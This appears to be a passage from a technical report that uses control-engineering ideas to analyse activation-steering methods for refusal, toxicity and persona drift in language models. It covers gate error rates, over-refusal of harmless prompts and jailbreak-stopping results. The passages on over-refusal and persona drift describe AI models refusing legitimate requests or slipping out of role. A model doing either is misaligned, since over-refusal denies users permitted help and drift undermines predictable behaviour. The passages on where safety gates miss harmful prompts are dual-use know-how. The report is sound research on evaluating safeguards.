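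The test was fairly easy, however. The gate had not been trained on the test prompts, but the harmful prompts in its training data closely resembled those in the test. The team made these harmful training prompts by asking another model, Mixtral 8x7B, to write new versions of Sorry-Bench's own prompts in a similar sentence format.

The harmless prompts were easier still. A typical Alpaca prompt is a request for two countries that use the euro, which differs from a request for an insult in topic, vocabulary and tone. A gate that reacted only to unpleasant words could do well on this test, so the false-alarm rate on Alpaca is likely to be lower than the rate on harmless questions about crime, medicine or computer security. XSTest is designed to catch gates that react only to such words. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), it pairs safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill a process",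 with unsafe prompts.

The way Lee and colleagues counted refusals probably inflates the refusal rates on harmful prompts, with or without steering. They counted an answer as a refusal if a trained classifier labelled it one or if it contained any phrase from a list. The list includes "sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "violence" and "harm", which can easily appear in an answer that complies with a harmful request. On harmless prompts, the unsteered models' refusal rates were at most 5.2%, so the list rarely mislabels ordinary answers.

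### The arithmetic of a gate

A gated model responds to each prompt like either the unsteered model or the always-on model. Lee and colleagues turned off random sampling in the demonstration notebook, so the models' answers can be compared directly. The gated model's answers matched the unsteered model's word for word on the four ordinary prompts and the always-on model's on the four legal prompts.

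Suppose the unsteered model refuses a share $r_0$ of harmless prompts, and the always-on model refuses a share $r_1$. If the gate raises a false alarm on a share $\mathrm{FPR}$ of harmless prompts (the false-positive rate), then

$$\text{refusal on harmless prompts} = (1-\mathrm{FPR})\,r_0 + \mathrm{FPR}\,r_1 = r_0 + \mathrm{FPR}\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Write $s_0$ and $s_1$ for the corresponding refusal rates on harmful prompts, and $\mathrm{TPR}$ for the share of harmful prompts that the gate detects (the true-positive rate). Then

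$$\text{refusal on harmful prompts} = s_0 + \mathrm{TPR}\,(s_1 - s_0)$$

FPR and TPR both equal 1 for always-on steering and 0 for an unsteered model. The formulas also separate the gate, which determines FPR and TPR, from the push, which determines $r_1$ and $s_1$. A developer can improve the two independently. *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation* (2025) draws the same distinction for rules of the form "if P, then Q", so that a developer can see whether detecting P or producing Q is the harder part of a task. In *PatchBench* (2026), always-on steering and CAST use the same refusal vector and strength, so any difference between their results comes from the gate.

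Solving the formulas for the detection rates gives an estimate of how well each gate worked. For Hermes 2 Pro,

$$\mathrm{FPR} \approx \frac{2.4 - 1.0}{91.8 - 1.0} \approx 1.5\%, \qquad \mathrm{TPR} \approx \frac{83.3 - 19.3}{98.0 - 19.3} \approx 81\%$$

The same calculation gives false-alarm rates between 0.3% and 7.0% across the seven models, and detection rates between 76% and 83% in six of them. In those six, the gates seem to have missed about a fifth of the harmful prompts, even though these prompts resembled the training data.

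The exception is Qwen 1.5 32B, for which the formula gives an impossible detection rate of 159%. With CAST, this model refused 390 of the 450 harmful prompts, ten more than with always-on steering. Both set-ups apply the same push to flagged prompts. Unless the difference is an effect of random sampling, the model must therefore have refused ten more of the unflagged prompts without steering than with it, which means the refusal vector sometimes turned a refusal into something else. The formulas assume that the push has the same average effect on flagged and unflagged prompts, and this case shows that it may not. They are most reliable when always-on steering changes the refusal rate a lot.

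Even an accurate gate can act mostly on the wrong prompts if harmful ones are rare. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and the gate detects 90% of those and raises false alarms on 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. The gate flags 90 harmful prompts and 198 harmless ones, so about 69% of its interventions fall on harmless prompts. In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, the share of interventions that are mistaken is

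$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi) + \mathrm{TPR}\,\pi}$$

To bring this below one half in the example, the gate would need a false-alarm rate under about 0.9%.

For most purposes, the gate is still far better than always-on steering. At Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rates, it would add about 71 correct refusals and 180 mistaken ones per 10,000 prompts, while always-on steering would add about 79 correct refusals and 8,990 mistaken ones. But even with the gate, the additional refusals would include more than twice as many ordinary questions as harmful requests.

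This also shows a problem with choosing the threshold by F1. Lee and colleagues ran their search on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, where the gate in the example scores 0.94. A stricter gate that detects 80% of harmful prompts and flags 0.2% of harmless ones scores 0.89, so the search would reject it. But if 1% of prompts are harmful, the first gate scores 0.46 and the stricter one scores 0.80. A developer should therefore run the search on a realistic mix of prompts, or weight the errors to match. Lee and colleagues note that moving $\theta$ makes the gate stricter or looser, but they did not explore this further.

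### Combining and reversing conditions

A single vector for "harmful" is too coarse, because a medical chatbot and a children's tutor should refuse different things. Lee and colleagues therefore built condition vectors for five topics: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 Alpaca prompts to fit each topic while keeping a similar sentence structure. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law". They computed each topic's vector by contrasting its prompts with the original prompts and those on the other four topics. This comparison is better controlled than Sorry-Bench against Alpaca, because the gate can't succeed by telling two datasets' writing styles apart.

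Developers can join several conditions with "or". The gate then switches on the push if any of them holds:

$$f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_{\text{hate}} h) > \theta_{\text{hate}} \ \text{ or } \ \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_{\text{legal}} h) > \theta_{\text{legal}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each condition can have its own layer and its own direction of comparison, and the code library can join conditions with "and" as well as "or". With "or", each added condition can add false alarms. If five conditions each misfire independently on 2% of ordinary prompts, the combined gate misfires on $1 - 0.98^5$, or about 9.6%, of them. A developer who adds topics may therefore have to tighten every threshold.

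One set of rules can also add refusals for some topics and, by subtracting the behaviour vector, remove them for others. Lee and colleagues used this method to change which topics a model refused, but found that the new refusals tended to be weaker, because a rule that suppresses refusal can conflict with one that induces it.

Reversing the comparison makes CAST steer the prompts it previously left alone. With a condition vector for health questions, the model then refuses everything except health questions. The developer doesn't have to list the unwanted topics, and the reversed comparison also worked on four topics that were absent from the training data: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. It worked better when the permitted topic was far from the others in meaning. For example, restricting a model to hate speech blocked other topics more effectively than restricting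 it to legal opinions. For most topics, the reversed comparison also worked better than instructing the model in the prompt what to refuse.

Reversing the gate swaps the effects of its two kinds of error. If the original gate detects 90% of health questions, the reversed gate pushes the model to refuse the other 10%, even though they are legitimate. Unrelated questions that the original gate mistook for health questions now get through, which is usually less serious. A threshold that suits "refuse health questions" may therefore be a poor choice for "refuse everything except health questions", even though both gates use the same measurement.

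### Why CAST is feedforward

CAST is conditional, but whether it is closed loop depends on whether a push has any route back to CAST's measurement.

CAST takes its measurement at one layer while the model processes the prompt. In all seven models of the main experiment, every steered layer comes after that one, so steering cannot change the measurement that triggered it. Steering could affect a later measurement through the words the model writes, but CAST takes no measurements after the first pass. CAST is therefore feedforward, like the weather compensator.

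The claim that CAST makes no later measurement is the step most open to doubt, because the paper is inconsistent about it. The main text mentions conditions in "the input or generated text", which suggests that the check continues while the model writes. The appendix states that the check happens only in the first full pass, because the condition concerns the prompt and repeating the check would take more computation. Lee's code confirms the appendix's account. It computes the similarity only on the first pass through the layer and reuses the stored result for the rest of the answer. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which compares CAST with a method that edits the weights, also runs the check only while the model processes the prompt.

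Engineers call a switch that holds its position like this a latch. Once the gate has fired, the push continues even if the model has already refused in its first sentence. Otherwise, the push stays off even if the model starts writing instructions for a bomb.

CAST also cannot detect that a push has failed. One prompt in the demonstration notebook asks how AI affects liability for medical malpractice. The gate correctly flagged it as legal, but the steered answer began "AI is not capable of making decisions, but it can only make suggestions", which isn't a refusal. The push failed more widely on Danube 3, which refused only 77.1% of harmful prompts even with the push always on, so a perfect gate would still have left more than a fifth of them without a refusal. A closed-loop controller could respond with a stronger push if its measurement reflected the failure.

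### Conditions triggered by generated text

A developer could follow the paper's main text literally and run the check again after every generated token. The new gate might catch a harmless-looking prompt that leads to a harmful answer. But if the gate still latches, it remains feedforward rather than closed loop, even though the text it monitors comes from the model it steers. There are no pushes to affect the measurements before the gate fires, and once it fires, the push stays on whatever the measurements are. A measurement that reflects an earlier push therefore never determines a later one.

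Steering becomes closed-loop when the gate can also switch off. Suppose the gate starts steering at token 40, the steering changes the next few words, and the similarity falls back below the threshold at token 50. If the gate then stops steering, its earlier action has helped determine its next one. Such a gate can avoid unnecessary steering in the rest of the answer, but it can also switch on and off repeatedly when the similarity stays near the threshold.

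Combining rules can create a loop by accident, because the code library lets a developer place one rule's check after the layer where another rule adds its vector. If the first rule adds its vector at layer 10 and the second takes its measurement at layer 12, that measurement includes the effect of the added vector. Lee and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by putting all the condition layers before the steered ones.

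Conversations with several turns are a more common source of feedback. By default, the library resets the latch after each response. If the developer then feeds the whole conversation back to the model as the next prompt, the new measurement averages over all of its tokens, including any refusal that earlier steering produced. CAST is then open loop within each answer but has a slow feedback loop from one answer to the next. The condition vector determines whether this loop strengthens or weakens the steering. If the wording of a refusal moves the average toward the harmful side, a model that has refused one harmless question becomes more likely to refuse the next.

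## Varying the strength with the input: gain scheduling

CAST steers a prompt at full strength or not at all. A measurement can also determine the strength of the steering, its direction, or which parts of the activation it changes. In control engineering, gain scheduling means using a rule fixed in advance to choose a controller's settings from a measured condition.

### Settings worked out in advance

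Suppose wind halves the warmth that the heated house gets from each kilowatt, from two degrees to one. A thermostat with a gain of 7 kilowatts per degree settles one degree below the dial setting in calm weather but 1.9 degrees below it in wind. Doubling the gain to 14 reduces the gap in wind to one degree. An engineer can calculate both gains beforehand, store them in a table and have the thermostat switch between them based on a wind gauge's reading. In a light wind, where each kilowatt adds 1.5 degrees, the average of the two gains leaves a gap of 0.9 degrees, which is close enough to one.

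*Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems* (Shamma and Athans, 1988) describes the general method of gain scheduling. The designer picks several operating points that cover the plant's range, approximates the plant as linear near each one, designs a linear controller for each, and interpolates between the controllers. Shamma and Athans list jet engines, submarines and aircraft among the systems where this works. *Research on gain scheduling* (2000), a survey by Rugh and Shamma, traces early uses to flight control and car engines.

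Nothing corrects the table once the system is running. If someone insulates the house, the stored gains are out of date, and the wind gauge cannot detect the change. The textbook section *Gain Scheduling* lists among the method's main limitations that modelling errors can degrade performance because the method does not adjust for them. In the house, the thermostat still compares the room temperature with the dial setting, so a poor gain reduces accuracy but leaves the feedback loop in place.

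Engineers have two rules of thumb for the scheduling variable, the quantity that selects the settings. It should capture the plant's nonlinearities, meaning that it should account for whatever makes the plant respond differently. It should also vary slowly. A lecture by Bernhardsson and Åström, *Gain Scheduling*, shows why speed matters, with an oscillator whose stiffness depends on a measured parameter $\theta$ between −1 and 1:

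$$\ddot x + 0.2\,\dot x + (1 + 0.5\,\theta)\,x = u$$

Their scheduled controller performs equally well at every fixed $\theta$, so testing each operating point separately would never reveal that the system becomes unstable when $\theta$ follows $\cos 2t$. The stiffness then rises and falls twice in each natural period of the oscillator, which feeds energy into the motion, much as a child pumps a swing by crouching and standing at the right moments.

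Theorems guarantee stability when the variable changes slowly enough. But Leith and Leithead write in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design* that engineers often cite these results and rarely work out how slow "slowly enough" is for their own system, because the quantities involved are hard to evaluate. In *Gain Scheduling* (1992), Shamma and Athans trace the requirement that the variable change slowly to fundamental control concepts.

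### An on-off gate and its threshold

The engineering software company MathWorks describes gain-scheduled systems as either interpolating or switching between controllers. An on-off gate is therefore a schedule with two entries, a push of zero and a push of $\alpha$. Its scheduling variable is the score that the gate compares with a threshold.

Suppose a gate decides at every token whether to steer, and does so whenever a harmfulness score exceeds 5. If five successive tokens score 4.9, 5.1, 4.8, 5.2 and 4.9, the gate switches four times, although the text has hardly changed. The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a higher threshold for switching on than for switching off. With thresholds of 5.5 and 4.5, the gate stays in its earlier state, on or off, for all five tokens. The gate then responds more slowly, since a score of 5.3 no longer starts the steering. CAST's latch is the extreme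 case, because once it is on, no score can switch it off before the answer ends.

Hysteresis may not stop switching that the steering causes. If a text scores 6 without steering and 4 with it, and both thresholds lie between those scores, the gate keeps turning on and off, only more slowly than with a single threshold. The designer then needs a wider gap between the thresholds, weaker steering, or steering whose strength changes gradually with the score.

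### Scaling the push by a detector's score

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) takes the gradual approach. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, put a detector at each steered layer. Its score $g$ is close to 1 for activations that look toxic and close to 0 for those that look neutral:

$$g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}, \qquad h' = \big(1 - g(h)\big)\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

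$T$ can be almost any steering operation. If $T$ adds $\alpha v$ to $h$, the rule becomes $h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v$, so the score $g(h)$ scales the added vector.

For toxicity, the team fitted the detectors to 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, and used 32 more non-toxic sentences as the steering target. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, a detector could separate the two groups by chance, so they first reduced each activation to five principal components. They also averaged the activations over each sentence, because nobody had labelled which words made it toxic. At run time, however, the detector scores single tokens, so it may be better at recognising a toxic sentence than at identifying the words that make it toxic. In an image generator, DSAS mostly blurred the right images but usually failed to confine the blur to the target object.

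The main test used TET, a set of prompts designed to draw out toxic text. For each method, the team chose the strength that lowered toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. The table shows toxicity in percent, with Contrastive Activation Addition as the method that steers at constant strength.

| Steering | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
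|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Constant push | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Same push, scaled by DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

Scaling the push lowered toxicity in every model, and MMLU scores stayed within 0.2 points of those under the constant push. The advantage over CAST is less clear, because on the larger Qwen model toxicity and MMLU scores were both 1.3 points lower with DSAS than with CAST. These results concern toxic wording, so they don't show how DSAS would affect refusals of harmless requests.

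If the detector has learned nothing, its score stays near 0.5 everywhere and DSAS steers at a constant half strength. A bad detector therefore brings back the side effects of always-on steering but does not remove the protection that steering provides.

A smaller experiment steered a model away from bananas and toward refusals. On an unrelated prompt beginning "Once upon a time", constant-strength steering made the model write computer code or quote an ancient Chinese text, while the versions with DSAS continued the story. On a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, DSAS detected the topic and the steering removed the bananas, but none of the three published continuations was the intended refusal. They moved on to cheese, other fruit and a garbled passage about a text file.

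### A push that vanishes on harmless prompts

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the detector and the steering vector with one matrix $\Delta$ at each steered layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta h$$

They collect activations from harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and those from harmful prompts as the columns of $H_m$. They then require

$$\Delta H_b = 0, \qquad \Delta H_m \approx R$$

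Every column of $R$ is the same refusal vector $r$. The condition on the left means that each row of $\Delta$ is perpendicular to every sampled harmless activation, or equivalently, lies in the null space of $H_b$. Setting $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ enforces this condition, where $P$ removes the component of an activation that lies in the span of the harmless samples. A regularised regression then chooses $\tilde\Delta$ so that harmful activations map as closely as possible to $r$.

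Because all the columns of $R$ are identical, the solution has a simpler form than a full matrix suggests. It reduces to $\Delta = r\,w^\top$ for a single vector $w$, so that

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w^\top h)\,r$$

AlphaSteer is therefore a fixed refusal vector multiplied by a score, and the regression is fit to make the score 0 on harmless prompts and 1 on harmful ones. Directional ablation has the same form, with $w = r = v$ and $\alpha = -1$. Unlike the DSAS score, $w^\top h$ has no upper or lower limit. In AlphaSteer, a score of 2 doubles the push toward refusal, and a score of −1 pushes the activation away from refusal.

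The refusal push is guaranteed to be exactly zero only for the sampled harmless activations and their linear combinations. Suppose the harmless samples are $(3, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$, a harmful one is $(4, 1)$, and $w = (0, 1)$. A new harmless prompt at $(4, 0.5)$ gets half the push that the harmful sample gets, because none of the harmless samples varied in that direction.

Collecting more samples helps but weakens the equation. Once there are more harmless prompts than dimensions, usually no direction is perpendicular to all of them, and the exact condition would force $\Delta$ to be zero. Sheng and colleagues therefore find the eigenvalues of $H_b H_b^\top$, which measure how much harmless activation lies along each direction, and treat a chosen percentage of the smallest as zero. What $P$ then lets through from the $N_b$ samples is small on average but not zero:

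$$\frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{i=1}^{N_b} \lVert P h_i \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N_b}\sum_{j \in S} \mu_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of eigenvalues $\mu_j$ treated as zero. The regression may also amplify this remainder considerably, because it has to turn small components of harmful activations into a full refusal vector. The constraint is therefore a good way to fit a detector, but it gives no guarantee for harmless prompts the designers have not sampled.

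The results are strong. Sheng and colleagues used seven attack methods to turn 100 harmful questions into jailbreaks. For harmless prompts, they used the safe questions in XSTest, which are a harder test than the everyday instructions in CAST's original evaluation. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Steering | Jailbreaks stopped | Safe XSTest questions answered | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
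| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 48.0 | 92.4 | 81 |
| | Constant push | 100.0 | 4.0 | 65 |
| | CAST | 80.6 | 90.0 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 91.9 | 91.2 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 |
| | Constant push | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 |
| | CAST | 67.3 | 93.6 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 24.7 | 82.0 | 79 |
| | Constant push | 99.4 | 6.0 | 0 |
| | CAST | 73.0 | 76.4 | 0 |
| | AlphaSteer | 98.2 | 79.2 | 79 |

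AlphaSteer stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as constant-strength steering and lowered XSTest scores by at most 2.8 points. It did worst on Llama against Cipher, an attack that disguises requests in code, stopping 63% of attempts.

The comparison with CAST is harder to interpret. Sheng and colleagues attribute CAST's scores of zero in mathematics to its gate misclassifying the problems as harmful prompts. On Llama, however, even a gate that fired on every problem would only make CAST equivalent to always-on steering, and the model still solved 65% of the problems under always-on steering with AlphaSteer's refusal vector. CAST must therefore have used a different or stronger steering vector, so the gates alone do not explain the gap between the two methods.

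AlphaSteer also did less well outside refusal. In the TET test, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues measured toxicity of 11.4%, 6.9% and 16.3% on their three models when steering with AlphaSteer. On Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this was worse than the constant push. They argue that AlphaSteer's matrix has so many parameters that it overfits when data are scarce. But in the one-vector form, the regression fits only about as many parameters as an ordinary linear detector, though that is still thousands.

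### Choosing which neurons to push

DSAS and AlphaSteer change the strength of a push but always apply the whole vector. GAPS, from Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, adds a gate for each neuron, by which they mean each single number in the activation. It works together with a token-level gate $g$, such as CAST's or DSAS's:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

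The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and each entry of $m^{\text{sep}}$ and $m^{\text{post}}$ is 0 or 1.

The separability gate $m^{\text{sep}}$ is fixed in advance. Each neuron's score is the estimated probability that a random example of the unwanted concept gives it a higher value than a random example of the wanted one. A neuron that carries no information about which concept is present scores 0.5. With 700 examples of each concept, the gate keeps only neurons that score below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

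The posterior gate $m^{\text{post}}$ runs at every token. The team fits one Gaussian (a bell curve) to the neuron's values on unwanted examples and another to its values on wanted examples. The gate steers the neuron only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted curve:

$$m_d^{\text{post}}(h) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \mathcal N\big(h_d;\ \mu_d^{\text{src}}, (\sigma_d^{\text{src}})^2\big) > \mathcal N\big(h_d;\ \mu_d^{\text{tar}}, (\sigma_d^{\text{tar}})^2\big)$$

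The label "src" marks the unwanted concept and "tar" the wanted one. If the "src" curve has a mean of 2, the "tar" curve has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1, the gate steers the neuron when its activation is above 1, halfway between the means.

This rule treats both concepts as equally likely beforehand, which Fereidouni and colleagues list as a limitation. If only 1% of contexts were toxic, the same calculation would put the threshold at 3.3. Unequal spreads cause another problem. Suppose the unwanted curve still has a mean of 2 but a standard deviation of 3. Values above 1.5 are then more likely under the unwanted curve, but so are values below −2.0. A neuron at −3 is already far on the wanted side, yet the gate pushes it further in the same direction. Checking which side of the wanted mean the neuron is on would prevent this.

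Fereidouni and colleagues steered layer 15 of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B, using RealToxicityPrompts and the same limits on lost capability as the DSAS test. On Gemma, 6.5% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.5% with DSAS, and 0.5% with DSAS and GAPS together. Adding GAPS to CAST lowered the toxic share from 3.7% to 2.1%. On Qwen, adding GAPS lowered it from 4.1% to 2.3% with DSAS and from 3.6% to 2.1% with CAST.

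On Gemma, the combination used more of the allowed performance loss than DSAS alone. Perplexity on Wikipedia was 16.1 without steering, 15.8 with DSAS and 16.5 with both, and the average probability of the correct MMLU option was 0.586, 0.573 and 0.569 respectively. The large drop in toxicity is therefore partly due to stronger steering within the same limits, which the neuron gates made possible.

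Most of the benefit came from checking each neuron's current value. The posterior gate alone beat the separability gate alone in seven of eight combinations of model, task and token-level gate. In all eight, it also beat a simpler rule that steers a neuron whenever its value falls in the normal range for the unwanted concept, even if the value fits the wanted concept better. The tests covered toxic text and the removal of topics such as football and clouds, but not harmful requests or over-refusal.

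### Choosing the direction

For the high-granularity concepts that Robertson and colleagues identified, the best direction changes with the input. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strength fixed and varies the direction with the input.

It works on the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. For each chosen head, the team sorts the activations from good examples into two to six clusters and does the same for the bad examples. They pair each bad cluster with a good one so that the lines joining the pairs are as nearly parallel as possible, and store one direction per pair. At run time, the head's activation $a$ selects a direction $v^*(a)$:

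$$a' = a + \alpha\,\sigma\,v^*(a)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the normal spread of that head's activations. One version picks the direction attached to the nearest cluster. The other, called min-perp, picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, to disturb its original meaning as little as possible. Both versions switch between stored entries without interpolating. IDEEA also has no off setting, so it steers every prompt.

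The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored on whether answers are both truthful and informative. Averaged over six models, min-perp raised this score by 34% relative to no steering. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which steers the same kind of heads with a single direction, raised it by 16%. Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), which applies the same projections to every input, raised it by 17%.

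Half of min-perp's average gain comes from Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from a very low start. On the other five models, the gains average 20% for min-perp, 21% for SEA and 6% for ITI. So choosing the direction based on the input clearly improves on adding a single direction, but it isn't the only way to do so.

Wang and colleagues argue that steering with a single direction tends to make a model give truthful but useless refusals. Their results for Llama 2 7B only partly support this. ITI raised the share of uninformative answers from 37% to 45%, but refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6%, and to 8% with min-perp. On malicious prompts from TET, Llama 3 8B gave safe responses 74% of the time without steering, 79% with ITI and 85% with IDEEA's nearest-cluster version. With a fixed feature from a sparse autoencoder, the rate was 92%.

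### Scheduling or feedback?

Control engineers distinguish schedules that depend on an outside condition, such as the wind, from schedules that depend on the plant's own behaviour. If the controller's actions change the scheduling variable, the schedule becomes part of a feedback loop. MathWorks' *LTV and LPV Modeling* warns that such schedules can create instabilities. In a companion example, *Hidden Couplings in Gain-Scheduled Control*, the system oscillates permanently after a large setpoint change if the gain is placed after the integrator instead of before it. Leith and Leithead note that these systems are harder to analyse because the output and the dynamics affect each other.

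All four methods can have loops of this kind, though on different axes.

| Method | Measured variable | What changes | How earlier pushes reach the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS | Detector's score at each layer and token | Strength | Through lower layers and the words written |
| AlphaSteer | $w^\top h$ at each steered layer | Strength | Through lower steered layers |
| GAPS | Value of each neuron in one layer | Which neurons | Only through the words written |
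| IDEEA | Activation of each chosen head | Direction | Through lower layers and the words written |

DSAS has the clearest feedback loop. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that if steering at a lower layer has moved an activation toward the neutral side, the next detector gives it a lower score, so the next push is weaker. Suppose that without steering, $w^\top h + b = 2$ at two successive layers, and that a full push at the lower layer would reduce the value at the next by 3. The lower detector's score is 0.88, so the next value falls to −0.64 and its score is only 0.34. If the detectors read the unsteered activations instead, both scores would be 0.88. By the test used in this report, DSAS is therefore closed-loop control along the layer axis.

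The team fitted the detectors to unsteered activations, so during steering the detectors in upper layers receive activations unlike their training data. The team also tested a version in which they trained the detectors and the steering operation together on steered activations. It performed about as well as the original, which they take as a sign that the mismatch does little harm.

But the loop weakens later pushes only if steering lowers the detector's score. Steering probably does this for toxicity, where the target and the neutral examples are both non-toxic text. In the banana experiment, the push aimed at refusals while the detector measured bananas, and nothing in the training required the push to lower the score. AlphaSteer doesn't guarantee a lower score either. Adding $\alpha(w^\top h)r$ multiplies the score by $1 + \alpha\,w^\top r$, and the null-space condition does not fix the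 sign of $w^\top r$. If it is positive and remains so through the layers, each push makes the next one larger. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $w^\top r = 0.5$, the score would grow by 20% at each steered layer, or about two and a half times over five layers.

IDEEA's feedback loop is a side effect of steering more than one head. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that steering an early head shifts the activations that later heads receive away from those used for clustering, so the stored directions may no longer be the best. GAPS avoids this by steering only one layer, but its gates run again at every token, so they respond to words that earlier steering helped to choose. The gates have no hysteresis, so a neuron near its threshold may switch on and off from one word to the next.

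### How far the analogy with aircraft goes

Gain scheduling carries over well to activation steering. The designer collects examples of the conditions that matter, prepares a response to each, and uses a measurement to choose among them. The main weakness also carries over, since a schedule is only as good as the examples behind it and nothing corrects it during use.

DSAS and AlphaSteer fall short of the rule that the scheduling variable should capture the plant's nonlinearities. The wind gauge in the house example indicates how much extra heat is needed, but a detector's score indicates only how likely a prompt is to need steering. The three prompts used earlier to illustrate a constant push needed pushes of 4, 2 and 0.5. A detector that is 95% sure about all three gives them the same push, which repeats much of the error of always-on steering within the group it selects. To avoid this,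 the size of the push would have to depend on the distance to the target, as it does in activation capping, which pushes only as far as the edge of a permitted range.

The rule about slow change fails from token to token, because a single word can turn a harmless sentence into an insult. An aircraft's altitude cannot change that abruptly between instrument readings. How much this matters depends on whether steering feeds back into the readings that control it. CAST's score can jump from one prompt to the next without destabilising anything, because steering does not affect the score within an answer. In DSAS and GAPS, steering changes later readings, so the stability theorems for slowly varying systems do not cover them.

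Aircraft designers also know the range of conditions they must cover. Bernhardsson and Åström give a flight example with four operating conditions marked on a chart of speed against altitude, and engineers can simulate flights between them. Nobody has such a chart for activations, because they have thousands of dimensions and users can type anything. The DSAS toxicity detector is fitted to 64 sentences, and no one can tell in advance which prompts lie far outside the region they cover. Interpolation is also uncertain. Although the midpoint of two tested altitudes is another altitude, an activation halfway between two clusters may not correspond to any text.

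## Correcting only when activations leave a permitted range

Unlike DSAS, activation capping sizes each push by how far the activation has to move. It measures the feature strength and does nothing if the value is within a permitted range. Otherwise, it pushes the activation just far enough to reach the edge of that range. The same measurement therefore serves as both detector and error signal.

### A floor under the feature strength

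Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced capping to keep chat models in their usual persona. With a direction $v$ of length one and a floor $\tau$, the rule is

$$h' = h - v\,\min\big(v^\top h - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

If the feature strength $v^\top h$ is at least $\tau$, the minimum is zero and the activation stays as it is. If it is lower, the rule adds the shortfall and the activation lands exactly on $\tau$. (Despite the name, this "cap" is a minimum. Replacing min with max turns it into a ceiling.)

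The table applies the rule to the three prompts used earlier to illustrate a constant push.

| Feature strength before steering | Push with a floor of 2 | Push with a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a floor of 2, every prompt gets the push it needs to reach 2. With a floor of 1, the last prompt is already in range and gets no push. A prompt at 3 would get no push with either floor, whereas a controller with a setpoint of 2 would lower it by one unit. Capping is thus a proportional controller with a gain of one that corrects errors in only one direction. It also erases differences between the prompts it corrects, since they all end up at the floor.

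### The Assistant Axis

Developers train chat models to answer as a helpful assistant, but the models can play other characters and sometimes slip out of the assistant's role during a conversation. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. To find a direction that measures it, they had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering 240 questions under five instructions per role. They averaged the activations separately for answers that fully adopted a role and for answers in the model's default persona. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average over all the roles, so it is a difference-in-means vector that contrasts the default persona with all the other characters.

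The main axis of variation among the roles points in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. Analysts and reviewers lie toward one end, and bards and ghosts toward the other.

Lu and colleagues then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The projection onto the axis stayed near its usual level when the user wanted help with code or writing. It fell when an emotionally troubled user confided in the model, or when the user pressed it about AI consciousness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on its previous position.

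### Choosing the floor and the layers

Lu and colleagues set the floor using the projections of 912,000 answers from the role-playing experiment, which included answers in the default persona. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between preventing harm and preserving capability. They note that the average default answer also lies near the 25th percentile.

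That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If the Assistant is near one end of the axis, most role-playing answers should score below it, and the Assistant's average score should be well above the 25th percentile. Counting percentiles down from the Assistant's end would remove the conflict. Under either reading, the floor is at a typical value for ordinary answers, not at the edge of the normal range.

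Capping had useful effects only when applied to several layers at once. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. This is probably because later layers can undo a single correction. Suppose an activation arrives at a layer one unit below the floor, and each of the next two layers lowers it by another unit along the axis. A cap at the first layer alone lifts the activation to the floor, but it is two units below the floor again after the third. With caps at all three layers, each cap raises the activation by one unit, so it leaves every layer at the floor.

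Capping at several layers meets the test for a closed loop because each correction affects the next measurement, giving feedback from one layer to the next. Capping also runs at every token, which creates a second feedback loop through the text the model writes.

### What capping achieved

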